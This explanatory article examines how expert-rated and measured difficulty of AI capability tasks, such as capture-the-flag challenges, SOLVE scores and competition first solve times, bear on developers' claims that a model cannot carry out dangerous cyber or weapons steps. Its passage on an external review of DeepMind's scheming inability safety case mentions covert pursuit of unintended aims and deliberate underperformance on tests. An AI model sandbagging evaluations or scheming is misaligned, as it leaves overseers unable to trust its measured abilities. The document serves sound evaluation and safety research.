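# Expert-Rated and Measured Difficulty of AI Capability Tasks

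## What makes a task hard, and why do claims that an AI cannot do something depend on it?

Expert-rated difficulty and measured difficulty are two ways of stating how hard a task is for people. An expert rating is a judgment, such as a label ("easy", "hard"), a score or an estimated time, made without timing anyone on the task. Measured difficulty is how long people took when they attempted the task, or what share of them succeeded. Tests of artificial intelligence use both, and they matter most in tests for dangerous abilities, where developers use them to argue that a model is too weak to cause a particular harm.

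A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes evaluations for dangerous abilities, in which testers give the model one or more tasks that should provide strong evidence of whether it is nearing a level of ability that would make severe harm possible.

Testers can rarely have a model carry out the harmful activity itself, such as attacking a working power grid. They instead use proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for a step of the real activity, called the threat step. For example, breaking into a purpose-built practice server is a proxy for breaking into a power company's network. A common proxy in cybersecurity is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the solver exploits a weakness in a program or server to find a hidden string of text, the flag. The *Beam Model Technical Report*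 (2026) describes a set of 50 such challenges from the security company Irregular, which also rated their difficulty. The model attempted the challenges with no human help and a limit of 1,000 commands.

Results on proxy tasks may not carry over to the real task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends proxies on ethical grounds and proposes a check on them. Researchers would score how similar tasks are to one another, and would apply a finding to a dissimilar task only after the proxies had predicted results on similar ones. As a modest threshold, the paper suggests that the proxies should explain more than a quarter of the variation in results not used to build the prediction.

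### The inability argument

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what an evaluation measured and which claims the measurement supports. In a test for dangerous abilities, testers measure failure on proxy tasks, while the developer usually wants to claim failure on the threat step. The claim that a model cannot carry out a threat step is an inability claim, and the argument for it runs like this:

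1. The model fails the proxy tasks.
2. For people, the proxy tasks are no harder than the threat step.
3. What is harder for people is, broadly, harder for models.
4. So the model fails the threat step.

Developers often leave this reasoning unstated. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* cites Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as saying that the companies implicitly rely on low benchmark scores to justify claims that their models are safe.

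Decisions about safeguards depend on such claims. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. When it launched an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, Anthropic was no longer sure enough of a similar claim. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tasks for weapons of mass destruction, and the company switched on stricter protections before it had settled whether the model needed them. It said that this takes longer to settle as models approach the threshold for those protections.

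A failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one, because a model may fail a task it could solve if it has a poor prompt, too few tools or too small a budget. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats test results as lower bounds on ability. Careful testing can narrow the gap between measured and actual ability, but the developer also needs figures for difficulty to show that the proxy tasks are no harder than the threat step.

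The link between how hard a task is for people and how hard it is for a model is an assumption. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) times people on cybersecurity tasks to track model capabilities, but its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily completes others that people find hard. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) relies on a similar assumption. It tells a language model that estimates cyber risk that capabilities tend to be correlated, then asks which other tasks "of similar or lower difficulty" a model at a given level could handle.

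### What safety cases require of difficulty

The fullest statements of the argument are in writing on safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses no unacceptable risk in the setting where people will use it. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use safety cases. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument otherwise. Buhl and colleagues expect cases for current AI systems to rest on what those systems cannot do, and cases for much more dangerous systems to rest on safeguards or on the system's good behaviour.

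*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out a standard structure for the inability argument. A red team, a group of people who play the attacker, lists strategies that users or the AI itself could use to cause a catastrophe. It then designs proxy tasks so that a model that can't do them couldn't carry out those strategies either. The model must fail even after fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task done well, and the developer must show that this training would have brought out the ability if the model had it. The inability must also last as long as the model is in use, and the red team must be good enough at thinking up strategies to compete with real attackers.

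Difficulty enters the argument only through the condition on the proxies. In one example, scoring above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development is the proxy for giving a terrorist a detailed recipe. In another, spotting authentication flaws from a list of relevant information is the proxy for breaking into a laboratory's servers. Both pairings are plausible because the proxy looks easier than the real task, but the condition includes no human completion times or difficulty ratings that would confirm this.

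Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers show a "margin of safety". Developers test the model on easier versions of a dangerous task, and the margin is the difference in difficulty between the version the model can manage and the real attack. They want a large margin because better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, can raise a model's ability after release. Their definition doesn't specify a unit, but the difficulty margin does. It is how many times harder the threat step is than the proxy tasks the model fails. If people need two hours for a failed proxy and ten for the threat step, the difficulty margin is five.

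The cybersecurity template in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) begins with risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the AI system raises a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. Developers must examine at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated abilities, on the reasoning that a model too weak to help there is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. They therefore need to rank scenarios by difficulty before they pick a proxy task.

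It then assigns two sets of capture-the-flag challenges to the scenario, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them, and sets score thresholds that correspond to different tiers of attacker. The thresholds are only as accurate as the evaluators' knowledge of how a non-expert and an apprentice would score using only internet search. Goemans and colleagues consider experiments the ideal way to measure this, though they note that volunteers may lack the motivation of real attackers. They also accept expert estimates of how each kind of attacker would do, so part of a safety case can rest on an expert rating that no measurement supports.

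The template gives two reasons why a proxy might be good. It may resemble a necessary step of the attack, or it may predict success at such a step. If a proxy exactly copied a necessary step, difficulty figures would be almost redundant, because an AI that cannot do that step cannot carry out the attack. But proxies are simplified and made safe, so someone still has to judge whether those changes made the task easier or harder than the original.

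Outside reviewers have found the inference from proxy task to threat step weak in practice. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. They judged that the failed tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model does badly on tasks like these, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the abilities that matter in real use. They objected mostly that the tests were narrow and that the model might have deliberately underperformed. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which reworks the same safety case, adds a doubt about the human baselines, which are recorded attempts by people under set conditions. These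 baselines are noisy, and the comparison reverses on two of the five tasks. The paper rates this doubt as moderate and still open, and it considers many of its listed doubts fatal to a case that rests on inability alone.

### Three definitions of difficulty

"Hard" can mean that a task takes a long time, that few people succeed at it, or that only people above a certain level of skill can do it. Goemans and colleagues use skill levels, while AISI uses the time an expert would need. For its suite of narrow cybersecurity tasks, AISI took these times from timed attempts for over a third of the tasks and from expert estimates for the rest. It uses them to estimate a model's time horizon, the human task length at which the model is predicted to succeed at a given rate. Under a fixed limit on the amount of text it could process, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was estimated to succeed 80% of the time on tasks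 that take experts 16 minutes.

Different definitions of difficulty can rank the same tasks differently. Copying out a long table by hand takes all day, but nearly everyone can do it. A puzzle that depends on one trick may take a specialist five minutes, while nine in ten beginners fail to solve it. The table is harder if difficulty is measured by time, and the puzzle is harder if it is measured by beginners' success rate. The difficulty of a proxy and a threat step can be compared only if the same definition is used for both.

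The difficulty figures for the proxy and the threat step must also refer to the same group of people. Suppose a proxy takes specialists one hour but would take a beginner ten, and an expert estimates that the threat step would also take a beginner ten. The threat step is then no harder than the proxy. Comparing the specialists' time on the proxy with the beginner's time on the threat step would still give an apparent difficulty margin of ten, which comes entirely from the difference between specialists and beginners.

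### Bias, noise and rank agreement

Ratings can be wrong in more than one way. In the invented example below, skilled practitioners attempted five tasks, and two experts, Ana and Ben, estimated how long each task took without seeing the results.

| Task | Measured time (minutes) | Ana's rating | Ben's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a scrambled message | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Guess a weak password | 30 | 15 | 15 |
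| Break into a faulty web form | 60 | 30 | 120 |
| Find the flaw in a small program | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Take over a practice server | 240 | 120 | 240 |

Ana's ratings are biased because every one is half the measured time. Averaging the ratings of a hundred experts with the same habit would still give half the measured time. Ben's ratings are noisy. He doubles two of the times, halves two and gets one right, so his errors cancel out across the set. Averaging over several experts also reduces noise. If four experts err independently, each typically by a factor of two, the typical error of their geometric average is a factor of about 1.4.

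Rank agreement is how closely two sets of figures match in the order they give the tasks, regardless of the absolute values. A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for no relation and −1 for exactly opposite orders. With *n* tasks and no ties, it is 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a task's ranks in the two orders. Ana scores 1. Ben swapped two neighbouring pairs, so four tasks are one place off and he scores 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

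So Ana has perfect rank agreement even though all her times are wrong by half, while Ben scores lower even though he is right on average. A high rank correlation between ratings and measurements therefore doesn't rule out bias in the ratings, and bias can be a more serious fault than poor ranking when the claim is that an AI cannot do something.

### Which errors are dangerous

Suppose a model fails to find the flaw in the small program, a task that Ana rated at 60 minutes but that actually takes practitioners 120. Another expert correctly estimated that the threat step takes the same practitioners 90 minutes. By these estimates, the threat step is one and a half times as hard as the failed task. It is actually easier, so the model might still manage it.

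The dangerous errors are underrating the difficulty of the proxies and overrating the difficulty of the threat step, because both make the inability claim look stronger than it is. If a proxy is harder than its rating, the model's failure on it is weaker evidence that the model cannot carry out the real attack, while failure on a proxy that is easier than its rating is stronger evidence. If the real attack is easier than the experts believe, the model may be closer to it than the argument allows, and if it is harder, the margin of safety is larger.

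The rule can be put as a formula. Let *p* be the proxy's rating divided by its true difficulty, and *t* the same ratio for the threat step. Then

true margin = rated margin × *p* / *t*.

In the example, *p* is 0.5 and *t* is 1, so the rated margin of 1.5 shrinks to 0.75. If Ana had also rated the threat step and halved it, as she halves everything, *t* would also have been 0.5, and her figures of 45 and 60 minutes would have correctly shown that the proxy was harder. A bias that affects both ratings equally cancels out, but it distorts the comparison when the two figures come from different people or methods, for instance when developers time people on the proxies and ask experts about the attack.

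Noise in the ratings can also bias results in one direction. Suppose a model can do any task that takes people less than 100 minutes. It breaks into the web form, which Ben rated at 120 minutes, but fails to find the flaw in the program, which he rated at 60. A developer looking for the easiest task that the model fails would pick the flaw-finding task, which Ben underrated. Even if ratings are right on average, the low-rated tasks that a model fails are disproportionately ones that deserved a higher rating. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks on which the model does badly. Choosing tasks that way would strengthen this effect.

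Testers often cannot measure the difficulty of threat steps because they cannot run the real activity, so they must rely on expert judgment, and the number of experts can be small. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but objected that the conclusion depended too heavily on a few people's subjective evaluations. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Averaging three independent opinions reduces their random error by about two fifths but does not reduce a bias that all three share.

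## How do experts rate difficulty without timing anyone?

An expert rating can be a number of points, a description of the person who could solve the task, an estimate in hours, or a score calculated from several smaller judgments.

### Points, skill tiers and hours

In many capture-the-flag competitions, the people who write a challenge decide how many points it is worth. *NYU CTF Bench* (2024), a collection of AI test tasks from New York University's annual competition, uses those points as its difficulty figures. They range from 1 to 500 and reflect the writers' subjective judgment. The points rank the challenges, but a 400-point challenge need not be four times as hard as a 100-point one, so the points can't be used to calculate a difficulty margin. Some other competitions lower a challenge's points as more teams solve it, which makes those points a measurement of how people did.

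Skill tiers instead name a type of person. OpenAI has grouped challenges by whether they come from high school, university or professional competitions. That label describes the competition, so an easy opening challenge in a professional contest still counts as professional. AISI uses tiers such as "beginner-level" and "expert-level". In its assessment of one Anthropic model, which OODA Loop reposted as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level challenges, which no model could finish before April 2025. "Expert-level" could mean that most experts solve the task, that a few do, or that only experts do, and these are different levels of difficulty.

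Estimated hours are easier to use in an inability claim, because they give a difficulty margin directly. Developers still have to choose tasks of the right length. To test whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do two to eight hours of an engineer's work, Anthropic used 42 coding tasks estimated to take more than one hour.

Some rules combine a type of person with a length of time. Terminal Bench is a benchmark in which AI agents work through a computer's command line, and the rules for its third version reject any task that an average undergraduate could solve in under a few days. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) draws on his experience reviewing tasks for the benchmark. He believes each task has a true difficulty that reviewers can only estimate, and admits that "even our own judgment may be off." He recommends running each task on several strong models, which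 often reveals that a task its writer thought was hard is easy, or the reverse. That check is useful for building a benchmark, but it cannot support a claim that models lack an ability, because if a developer rates a task as hard because models fail it, the rating adds no evidence beyond the failure itself.

Bercovich also argues that difficulty should be conceptual, and that making a task longer does not make it better. A rater who follows him would give a low difficulty rating to a task that takes people days of reading logs, while a rater who estimates how many hours a task takes would call it hard.

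### How SOLVE works

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* describes a more structured scheme, whose name stands for Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities & Exploits. The company wanted to be able to say, for example, that a model consistently solves challenges at level 3, struggles at level 5 and fails at level 7, without paying people to attempt them all. A rater who knows the challenge and its intended solution scores four components from 0 to 10:

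- Code analysis: how readable, long and complicated the code is, and how much of it is open to attack.
- Vulnerability discovery: how complicated the flaw is, how many types of flaw the challenge contains, and whether they lie in one function or depend on several programs.
- Exploit development: how hard it is to write a working attack once the solver knows the flaw, how many techniques this takes, and how much code the solver needs to deliver the attack.
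- Expert knowledge: how much the solver must know beyond general security skills, for instance about cryptography.

A formula called a smooth maximum then combines the four, so that the total stays close to the score of the hardest component. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, a short notice about a 2026 extension of the scheme, confirms that both versions combine scores in the same way, and Irregular later published the formula. For *n* components with scores *c*₁ to *c*ₙ,

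score = ln(*e*^*c*₁ + … + *e*^*c*ₙ − (*n* − 1)).

The subtraction stops components with a score of zero from adding anything.

Suppose a login page passes whatever a visitor types straight into a database query, and the solver can read the page's 50 lines of code. A rater might give it 1 for code analysis, 2 for vulnerability discovery, 2 for exploit development and 0 for expert knowledge. The total is ln(2.7 + 7.4 + 7.4 + 1 − 3), or 2.7. If the same flaw were in 50,000 lines of code, the rater might raise code analysis to 6, which would bring the total to 6.0 with the other three scores unchanged.

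Irregular divides the scale into four bands and describes who could solve the challenges in each, but gives no times. Anthropic added times in hours in two of its system cards, the documents in which it reports tests of a new model.

| Band | Score | Who can solve it | Hours, Claude 3.7 Sonnet card | Hours, Claude 4 card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0–3.9 | A newcomer to security research | Under 3 | Under 1.5 |
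| Medium | 4.0–6.9 | An experienced researcher | 3–5 | 1.5–4 |
| Hard | 7.0–8.9 | An expert researcher | Well over 5 | Well over 4 |
| Expert | 9.0–10 | Someone with top research skills | None given | None given |

Both cards attribute the hours to expert consultation and human baseline data, but the upper limit for Easy in the second card is half that in the first. In the second card, Anthropic called the times "very rough" and explained that they were for one person, not the first solve time of an experienced team. The change affects the difficulty margin. If a threat step takes six hours and a model fails a challenge at the top of the Easy band, the margin is two using the first card's limit and four using the second's.

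The formula implies a much steeper scale than either card does. Two components that each score 3.0 combine to 3.7, as they would if each extra point multiplied the work by about 2.7, and three points by about 20. In the Claude 4 card, the Medium band covers three points, but its longest time is only 2.7 times its shortest. SOLVE scores can therefore rank challenges, but not show how many times harder one is than another.

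### What developers have done with SOLVE scores

Irregular says that Anthropic "and others" have adopted SOLVE, but does not name the others. Irregular also used SOLVE scores in its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation*.

Anthropic used the difficulty ratings to decide which challenges to give Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model solved 13 of 23 Easy challenges and 4 of 13 Medium ones, and Anthropic did not run the harder ones because the model had not done well across a broad range of Medium challenges. It would have run them if the model had solved Medium challenges in three categories, including attacks on networks and on server software, or if experts had judged that the model greatly helped unsophisticated attackers.

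Stopping at Medium is safe only if a model that fails there would also fail everything rated higher. Results for the next model, Claude Opus 4, mostly fit that assumption. Across the five categories that Anthropic broke down by difficulty, it solved 23 of 29 Easy challenges, 5 of 15 Medium and 3 of 14 Hard. But in reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), it failed both Medium challenges and solved the only Hard one, which a tester who stopped at Medium would have missed.

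Some of these ratings were also for challenges the published scheme doesn't cover. Version 0.5 of SOLVE is for challenges in which the solver can read the code and must find and exploit a flaw in it. Irregular excludes simulated network attacks, among other types. Anthropic nevertheless rated one network challenge as Easy and three as Medium. It treats network challenges as key indicators of catastrophic risk, but unless the raters had an unpublished extension, the scheme gave them little guidance on how to rate these challenges.

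SOLVE+ fills much of this gap. It keeps vulnerability research and exploit development and adds reconnaissance, staying hidden, social engineering (tricking people into helping an attack), and planning. The rater divides an attack into steps and scores every ability except planning at each step, using written descriptions of each number. In one part of reconnaissance, for instance, a 0 means that the solver already has the target's exact address, and a 10 means that the target actively tries to avoid being found. The formula combines the ability scores within each step, combines the steps, and adds one-fifth of the planning score once for the whole attack.

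Irregular tried this on a ten-step attack that the research organisation MITRE had modelled on a Russian espionage group. The hardest step scored 3.4, and the whole attack scored 5.4, including about 0.8 for planning. Every step therefore falls in SOLVE's Easy band, while the whole attack is Medium.

Because the formula gives most weight to the highest score, it tends to overstate difficulty when ratings are noisy. Suppose four components all deserve a 6, and the rater is typically a point off on each, as often too high as too low. The total will on average be about a third of a point too high, because the components the rater overrated get the most weight. This is dangerous for a threat step, because it makes the step look harder than it is.

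### Adding scores instead

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE-Bench*, tested whether AI agents could rediscover published findings about machine learning when given only the research question. They rated each of their 30 main tasks from 1 to 3 on three axes:

- Conceptual decomposition: whether there is one direct test to run or a study with several stages to design.
- Confounds and causality: whether a simple comparison is enough or the solver must build careful controls.
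- Measurement and analysis: whether one standard metric is enough or the solver needs complex estimates and checks.

The sum of the three scores gives the label: 3–4 is Easy, 5–6 is Medium and 7–9 is Hard. One Easy task, measuring how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information sits in a long text, scored 1 on every axis. Testing a model for racial bias in medical predictions scored 3, 3 and 2, which makes it Hard. The solver must remove every racial indicator from patients' notes and add back only a label for race, so that nothing else differs.

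A sum gives less weight to a single hard part than a smooth maximum does. A task with scores of 3, 1 and 1 totals 5 and ranks below one with three 2s, which totals 6, although the first contains the hardest single part. A maximum describes a task better if one part stops most solvers, as a trick does in some hacking challenges, while a sum is better if every part simply takes more work.

Wang and colleagues found that the agents' average scores fell from Easy to Medium to Hard tasks, and took this as support for the rubric. They had assigned the labels without regard to the agents' performance, so the result is a fair test of whether the labels predict difficulty for AI. It doesn't show how hard people would find the tasks, since nobody timed researchers on them.

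### The solver a rater has in mind

Every rating depends on assumptions about who is solving the task and what they have to work with, though some schemes describe that person only vaguely.

| Rating | Imagined solver | What the solver has | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author points | A team in the competition | The challenge files and any hints | The team's skill, and how much harder one more point is |
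| AISI's tiers | A beginner or an expert | Not part of the label | How long the person may take, and how often they succeed |
| Anthropic's hours | One person working alone | The challenge | That person's level of skill |
| SOLVE | A newcomer, an experienced researcher or an expert | The source code and any hints | The time allowed, and how often such a person succeeds |
| FIRE-Bench | A researcher of no stated level | The research question, data and evaluation criteria | The researcher's training and the hours needed |
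| Terminal Bench 3 | An average undergraduate | The task's instructions and files | The student's subject, and whether help is allowed |

Small changes in a challenge's setup can greatly change its difficulty. Irregular's examples include whether the solver can read the server's code, whether the program already runs with full control of the machine, and whether there is a hint. Irregular refuses to score Heartbleed, a well-known flaw in encryption software, on its own, because a rater would first have to know what information the attacker starts with and what the attacker wants. A rating for a challenge with a hint therefore does not apply to a model that attempts it without one.

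Task writers can also assume the solver has information that a real solver would lack. Bercovich warns of reference solutions that go straight to the answer without investigating the problem, because the writer already knew the cause. A writer who judges difficulty by the length of such a solution will rate the task too easy, because the solution omits the work of finding the cause.

### How far raters agree

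Few published figures show how closely experts' difficulty ratings agree. Irregular acknowledges that experts may give the same vulnerability different SOLVE scores, and hopes that more precise definitions will reduce the differences. Its staff now review one another's scores before the company launches a new attack scenario. Neither announcement gives a figure for agreement between raters. Wang and colleagues checked their automatic grading against human judgment on a third of the reference cases, but report no such check for their difficulty labels.

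A test of SOLVE on 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023 is the closest thing to a comparison between raters. In that Australian competition, 1,424 teams solved at least one challenge. Irregular compared SOLVE's scores with the challenge writers' labels, which ranged from "beginner" to "hard", and found an R² of 0.79. R² is the share of the variation in one set of figures that a straight-line relationship with another set explains. The scores also correlated with the competition results, with an R² of 0.83 for the number of teams that solved each challenge and 0.72 for first solve time, both on logarithmic scales. Those two results had an R² of 0.88 with each other, and Irregular did not expect any rating to exceed that.

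The figures are high, but the test was small. Irregular chose the 16 challenges, the competition was already over, and the announcement does not state whether the raters had seen the results. R², like rank agreement, cannot detect a constant bias. Irregular judged SOLVE "comparable" to the authors' labels as a predictor. SOLVE's main advantage is that it also shows which part of a challenge is hard.

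Small disagreements between raters can change a task's label. In FIRE-Bench, 25 of the 30 tasks would move to a different category if a second rater differed by one point, in the right direction, on a single axis. With SOLVE, the effect depends on which component the raters disagree about. If a second rater gave the short login page 4 instead of 2 for exploit development, its total would rise from 2.7 to 4.1, moving it from a newcomer's challenge to one for an experienced researcher. The same disagreement about the 50,000-line version would raise the total only from 6.0 to 6.1.

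### Why testers rely on ratings

Even testers who also time people, such as AISI, commonly use ratings, mainly because they cost less. To measure the difficulty of new challenges through a competition, testers need enough players to attempt them, and the results are hard to compare with those of other competitions, which attract teams of different skill. Paying people to attempt the challenges is also expensive. If three specialists each spent four hours on each of 50 challenges, they would need 600 hours in total, while one rater who studied each challenge for an hour would need 50. The saving is smaller for complicated challenges, because a rater who did not write the challenge must first learn the flaw and the intended solution.

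Ratings are also available sooner. Designers score a SOLVE+ scenario while creating it, before any model attempts it, so the score can help decide when to use the test and what it measures.

Secrecy is another reason not to time people. Anthropic had outside experts write its challenges on attacking server software to guarantee that the challenges were not in the model's training data. If they were used in a public competition, solutions might appear online and enter later models' training data. Private timing sessions avoid publication but still show the material to more people, which is a particular problem when a task contains details that could help an attacker.

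Some tasks, such as attacks on working systems, are too dangerous to give to volunteers, and others are too long. A full cyber operation can take an expert weeks or months, so timing even a few people on one would be a major project.

SOLVE does not cover every threat step. Its raters must already know a flaw to judge how hard it is to find, so they cannot score the search for one that nobody has discovered. But Anthropic cites discovering new vulnerabilities as an example of the abilities most likely to let a poorly resourced state operate like a top-tier hacking group, which is the more serious of its two levels of cyber threat.

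## What do competition solve times and solve counts measure?

Capture-the-flag competitions let testers measure task difficulty with little extra work, because hundreds of teams have already attempted the tasks. Organisers usually publish a set of separate challenges, and teams work on them in any order for a day or more. A team that finds a flag submits it to the competition's website, which awards points and logs the time.

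The logs contain up to three indicators of a challenge's difficulty. First solve time, also called first blood, is the time until the first team solved the challenge. The solve count is the number of teams that solved it. Some competitions also lower a challenge's point value with each solve, which makes its final points a third indicator. None of the three directly measures how long a typical person needs.

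### Cybench

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) built *Cybench*, a benchmark of 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions. They measured difficulty by first solve time, which they considered more objective than points that organisers choose in advance. The times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes.

Eight models attempted each challenge once. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of them, and no model solved a challenge with a first solve time above 11 minutes. Zhang and colleagues concluded that first solve time strongly indicates how hard a task is for AI agents. First solve time separated the easy challenges from the rest but did not order the easy ones well. All eight models solved one challenge with a first solve time of 9 minutes, but none solved another with a time of 4 minutes.

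The 11-minute ceiling also depended on the test's set-up, which gave each agent 15 steps and a memory of the last three. When US and UK government testers gave a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100 steps, it solved a challenge with a first solve time of 75 minutes. By April 2026, Anthropic had tested Claude Mythos Preview on 35 of the challenges, and the model solved every one in all ten attempts. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough for leading models.

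Cybench's times still matter because other researchers have used them as reference points. Zhang and colleagues had to reconstruct them differently for each competition.

| Competition | Challenges | Teams | Source of the first solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack The Box | 17 | 4,493 | Fastest of the eight teams that solved everything, counted from the start of the competition |
| SekaiCTF | 12 | 981 | Automatic announcements, counted from each challenge's release |
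| Glacier | 9 | 831 | Automatic announcements, counted from the start |
| HKCert | 2 | Over 500 | Estimates from organisers' messages |

For Hack The Box, a team outside the eight may have been faster. For one HKCert challenge, the organisers announced the first solves 4 hours 52 minutes into the competition. Zhang and colleagues recorded a time of 52 minutes because they assumed that the challenge belonged to a second wave released at four hours. They based this assumption partly on the organisers' "easy" label, so the recorded time depends in part on an expert rating. If the challenge was open from the start, the actual time was more than five times as long.

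### Why the first team is not the typical team

A first solve time is the fastest of many teams' results, so it is likely to be shorter when more teams enter. The example below uses invented assumptions to show how large this effect can be.

Suppose each team is one person, all *n* teams start a challenge together, and all keep going until they solve it. Their times follow a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 1. This means that the logarithms of the times form a bell curve, and about two-thirds of the teams take between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median. If *F*(*t*) is the probability that any one team finishes by time *t*, the probability that none has finished is (1 − *F*(*t*))ⁿ. The median first solve time is the point at which this equals one half, so

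*F*(*t*) = 1 − 0.5^(1/*n*).

For 100 teams, *F*(*t*) is 0.0069. That point is 2.46 standard deviations below the middle of the bell curve. Since *e*^2.46 is about 12, the first team is typically about 12 times faster than the median team.

| Teams | How many times quicker the first team is than the median | Median time if the first solve takes 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 3 hours |
| 100 | 12 | Nearly 8 hours |
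| 1,000 | 25 | 16 hours |

Turnout alone can change a challenge's first solve time about fivefold. If the median team takes eight hours, the first solve would come after about 1 hour 47 minutes with ten teams and 20 minutes with 1,000.

The multiplier also depends on how much the teams' solve times vary. With 100 teams, it falls to 3.4 if the log standard deviation is 0.5 and rises to 40 if it is 1.5, so no single multiplier converts first solve times into typical times. Solve times probably vary more for a challenge that depends on one trick than for one that takes steady work, so two challenges with the same first solve time can take a typical entrant very different amounts of time.

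This error makes claims that a model cannot do something look stronger than they are. Suppose a model fails a challenge with a first solve time of 40 minutes, and an expert correctly estimates that the threat step would take an ordinary practitioner ten hours. Dividing ten hours by 40 minutes gives an apparent difficulty margin of 15. But if 100 teams entered and ordinary practitioners are as fast as the median team in the illustration, they would need nearly eight hours for the failed challenge, so the true margin is 1.3.

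The fastest teams may also have skills that many security professionals lack. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a competition in which the top human teams kept pace with AI agents. When asked how, the players credited long experience of such competitions and familiarity with the standard techniques. Teams can also divide the work. If five people spend 40 minutes on a challenge, they use 3 hours 20 minutes of labour. They also have a reason to rush, because the first team to solve a challenge can earn extra points or a prize.

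### Late starts, parallel work and skipped challenges

Other errors make challenges look harder than they are. Organisers usually measure first solve time from the challenge's release, but a team may not open the challenge until hours later.

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) measured this delay in a ten-day competition on manipulating AI chatbots. The median team solved its first challenge 13.6 hours after the competition began, but only 19 minutes after it first opened a challenge. Most of the difference reflects when people were free to play. The delay has less effect on the time of a challenge's first solve by any team, since only one fast team has to start promptly, and in a large competition at least one team probably opens each easy challenge immediately.

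Solve times are more likely to be inflated for hard challenges, because strong teams may leave them until last. If the best team spends five hours on other challenges and then one hour on the hardest, the recorded time for the hardest is six hours. Working on several challenges in parallel also inflates the times. Cybench's Hack The Box times are especially likely to be inflated, since they come from eight teams that each solved every challenge, and the clock started with the competition. Some of the gap in solve times between the easy and hard challenges may therefore reflect the order in which those teams worked.

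First solve times are longer when competitors start a challenge late or work on several at once, and shorter when there are many competitors. These effects don't necessarily cancel out. The number of competitors probably matters more for an easy challenge in a large competition, while delays could matter more for a hard challenge in a small competition.

Skipped challenges mainly distort solve counts. In the chatbot competition, 74 teams solved the final challenge. That is 15% of the 504 registered teams, 34% of the 217 active teams (those that solved at least one challenge), and 44% of the 170 that opened the final one. The share of active teams that could solve it is likely closer to 34% than 44%, because most of the teams that skipped it would probably have failed. The 47 active teams that never opened it had all solved fewer than ten other challenges, and of the 46 teams in that range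 that did try it, only one succeeded.

Hack The Box, the company behind several of these competitions, has a better record of time. It estimates difficulty from the median time between a participant first opening a challenge and submitting the flag. This excludes any delay before they open the challenge, though it still counts time spent sleeping or working on something else. People who never find the flag have no finishing time, so the median for a hard challenge describes only the stronger players.

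### How first solve times affected an estimate of AI progress

In 2025 Sean Peters, a software engineer, used METR's method to estimate AI time horizons for offensive cybersecurity. He combined five sets of tasks, ranging from one-second terminal commands to Cybench's day-long challenge. Only Cybench had competition times. He estimated times for 150 challenges from two other sets with help from an AI model, using Cybench challenges as reference points. Any bias in Cybench's first solve times could therefore carry over to those estimates.

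Peters found that the best models had a 50% time horizon of about six minutes, a tenth of what METR had found for software tasks. A reader objected that first solve times represent the fastest group, not a typical expert, which makes them hard to compare with other human times. Peters agreed, and accepted that these times "could be a significant contributor" to the low result because he had relied mainly on them for the other competition challenges.

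Under the earlier illustration's assumptions, the fastest of about 65 teams would be ten times quicker than the median, enough to explain the whole gap. But Peters also limited each model to one attempt per task and a small number of commands, and suggested that hacking may be harder for models than programming.

Petrov and Volkov reached a very different figure from Peters's at about the same time. Counting human times from when players opened each challenge, they found that AI agents had a 50% chance of solving challenges that took people about an hour. The estimate stayed at the same order of magnitude whichever share of the top human teams they compared the agents with. Peters used different agents and challenges, so the timing method cannot explain the whole difference. A later study by Lyptus drew on ten security professionals.

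The bias may also have led Peters to underestimate the rate of progress. He found that time horizons doubled about every five months, and at that rate a tenfold error equals about 17 months of progress. Underestimating every task's time by the same factor would not change the doubling time. But his times for the very short tasks, which mattered most for older models, did not depend on first solve times. If he underestimated only the longer tasks' times, he underestimated newer models' horizons more than older models', and the true doubling time was shorter than five months.

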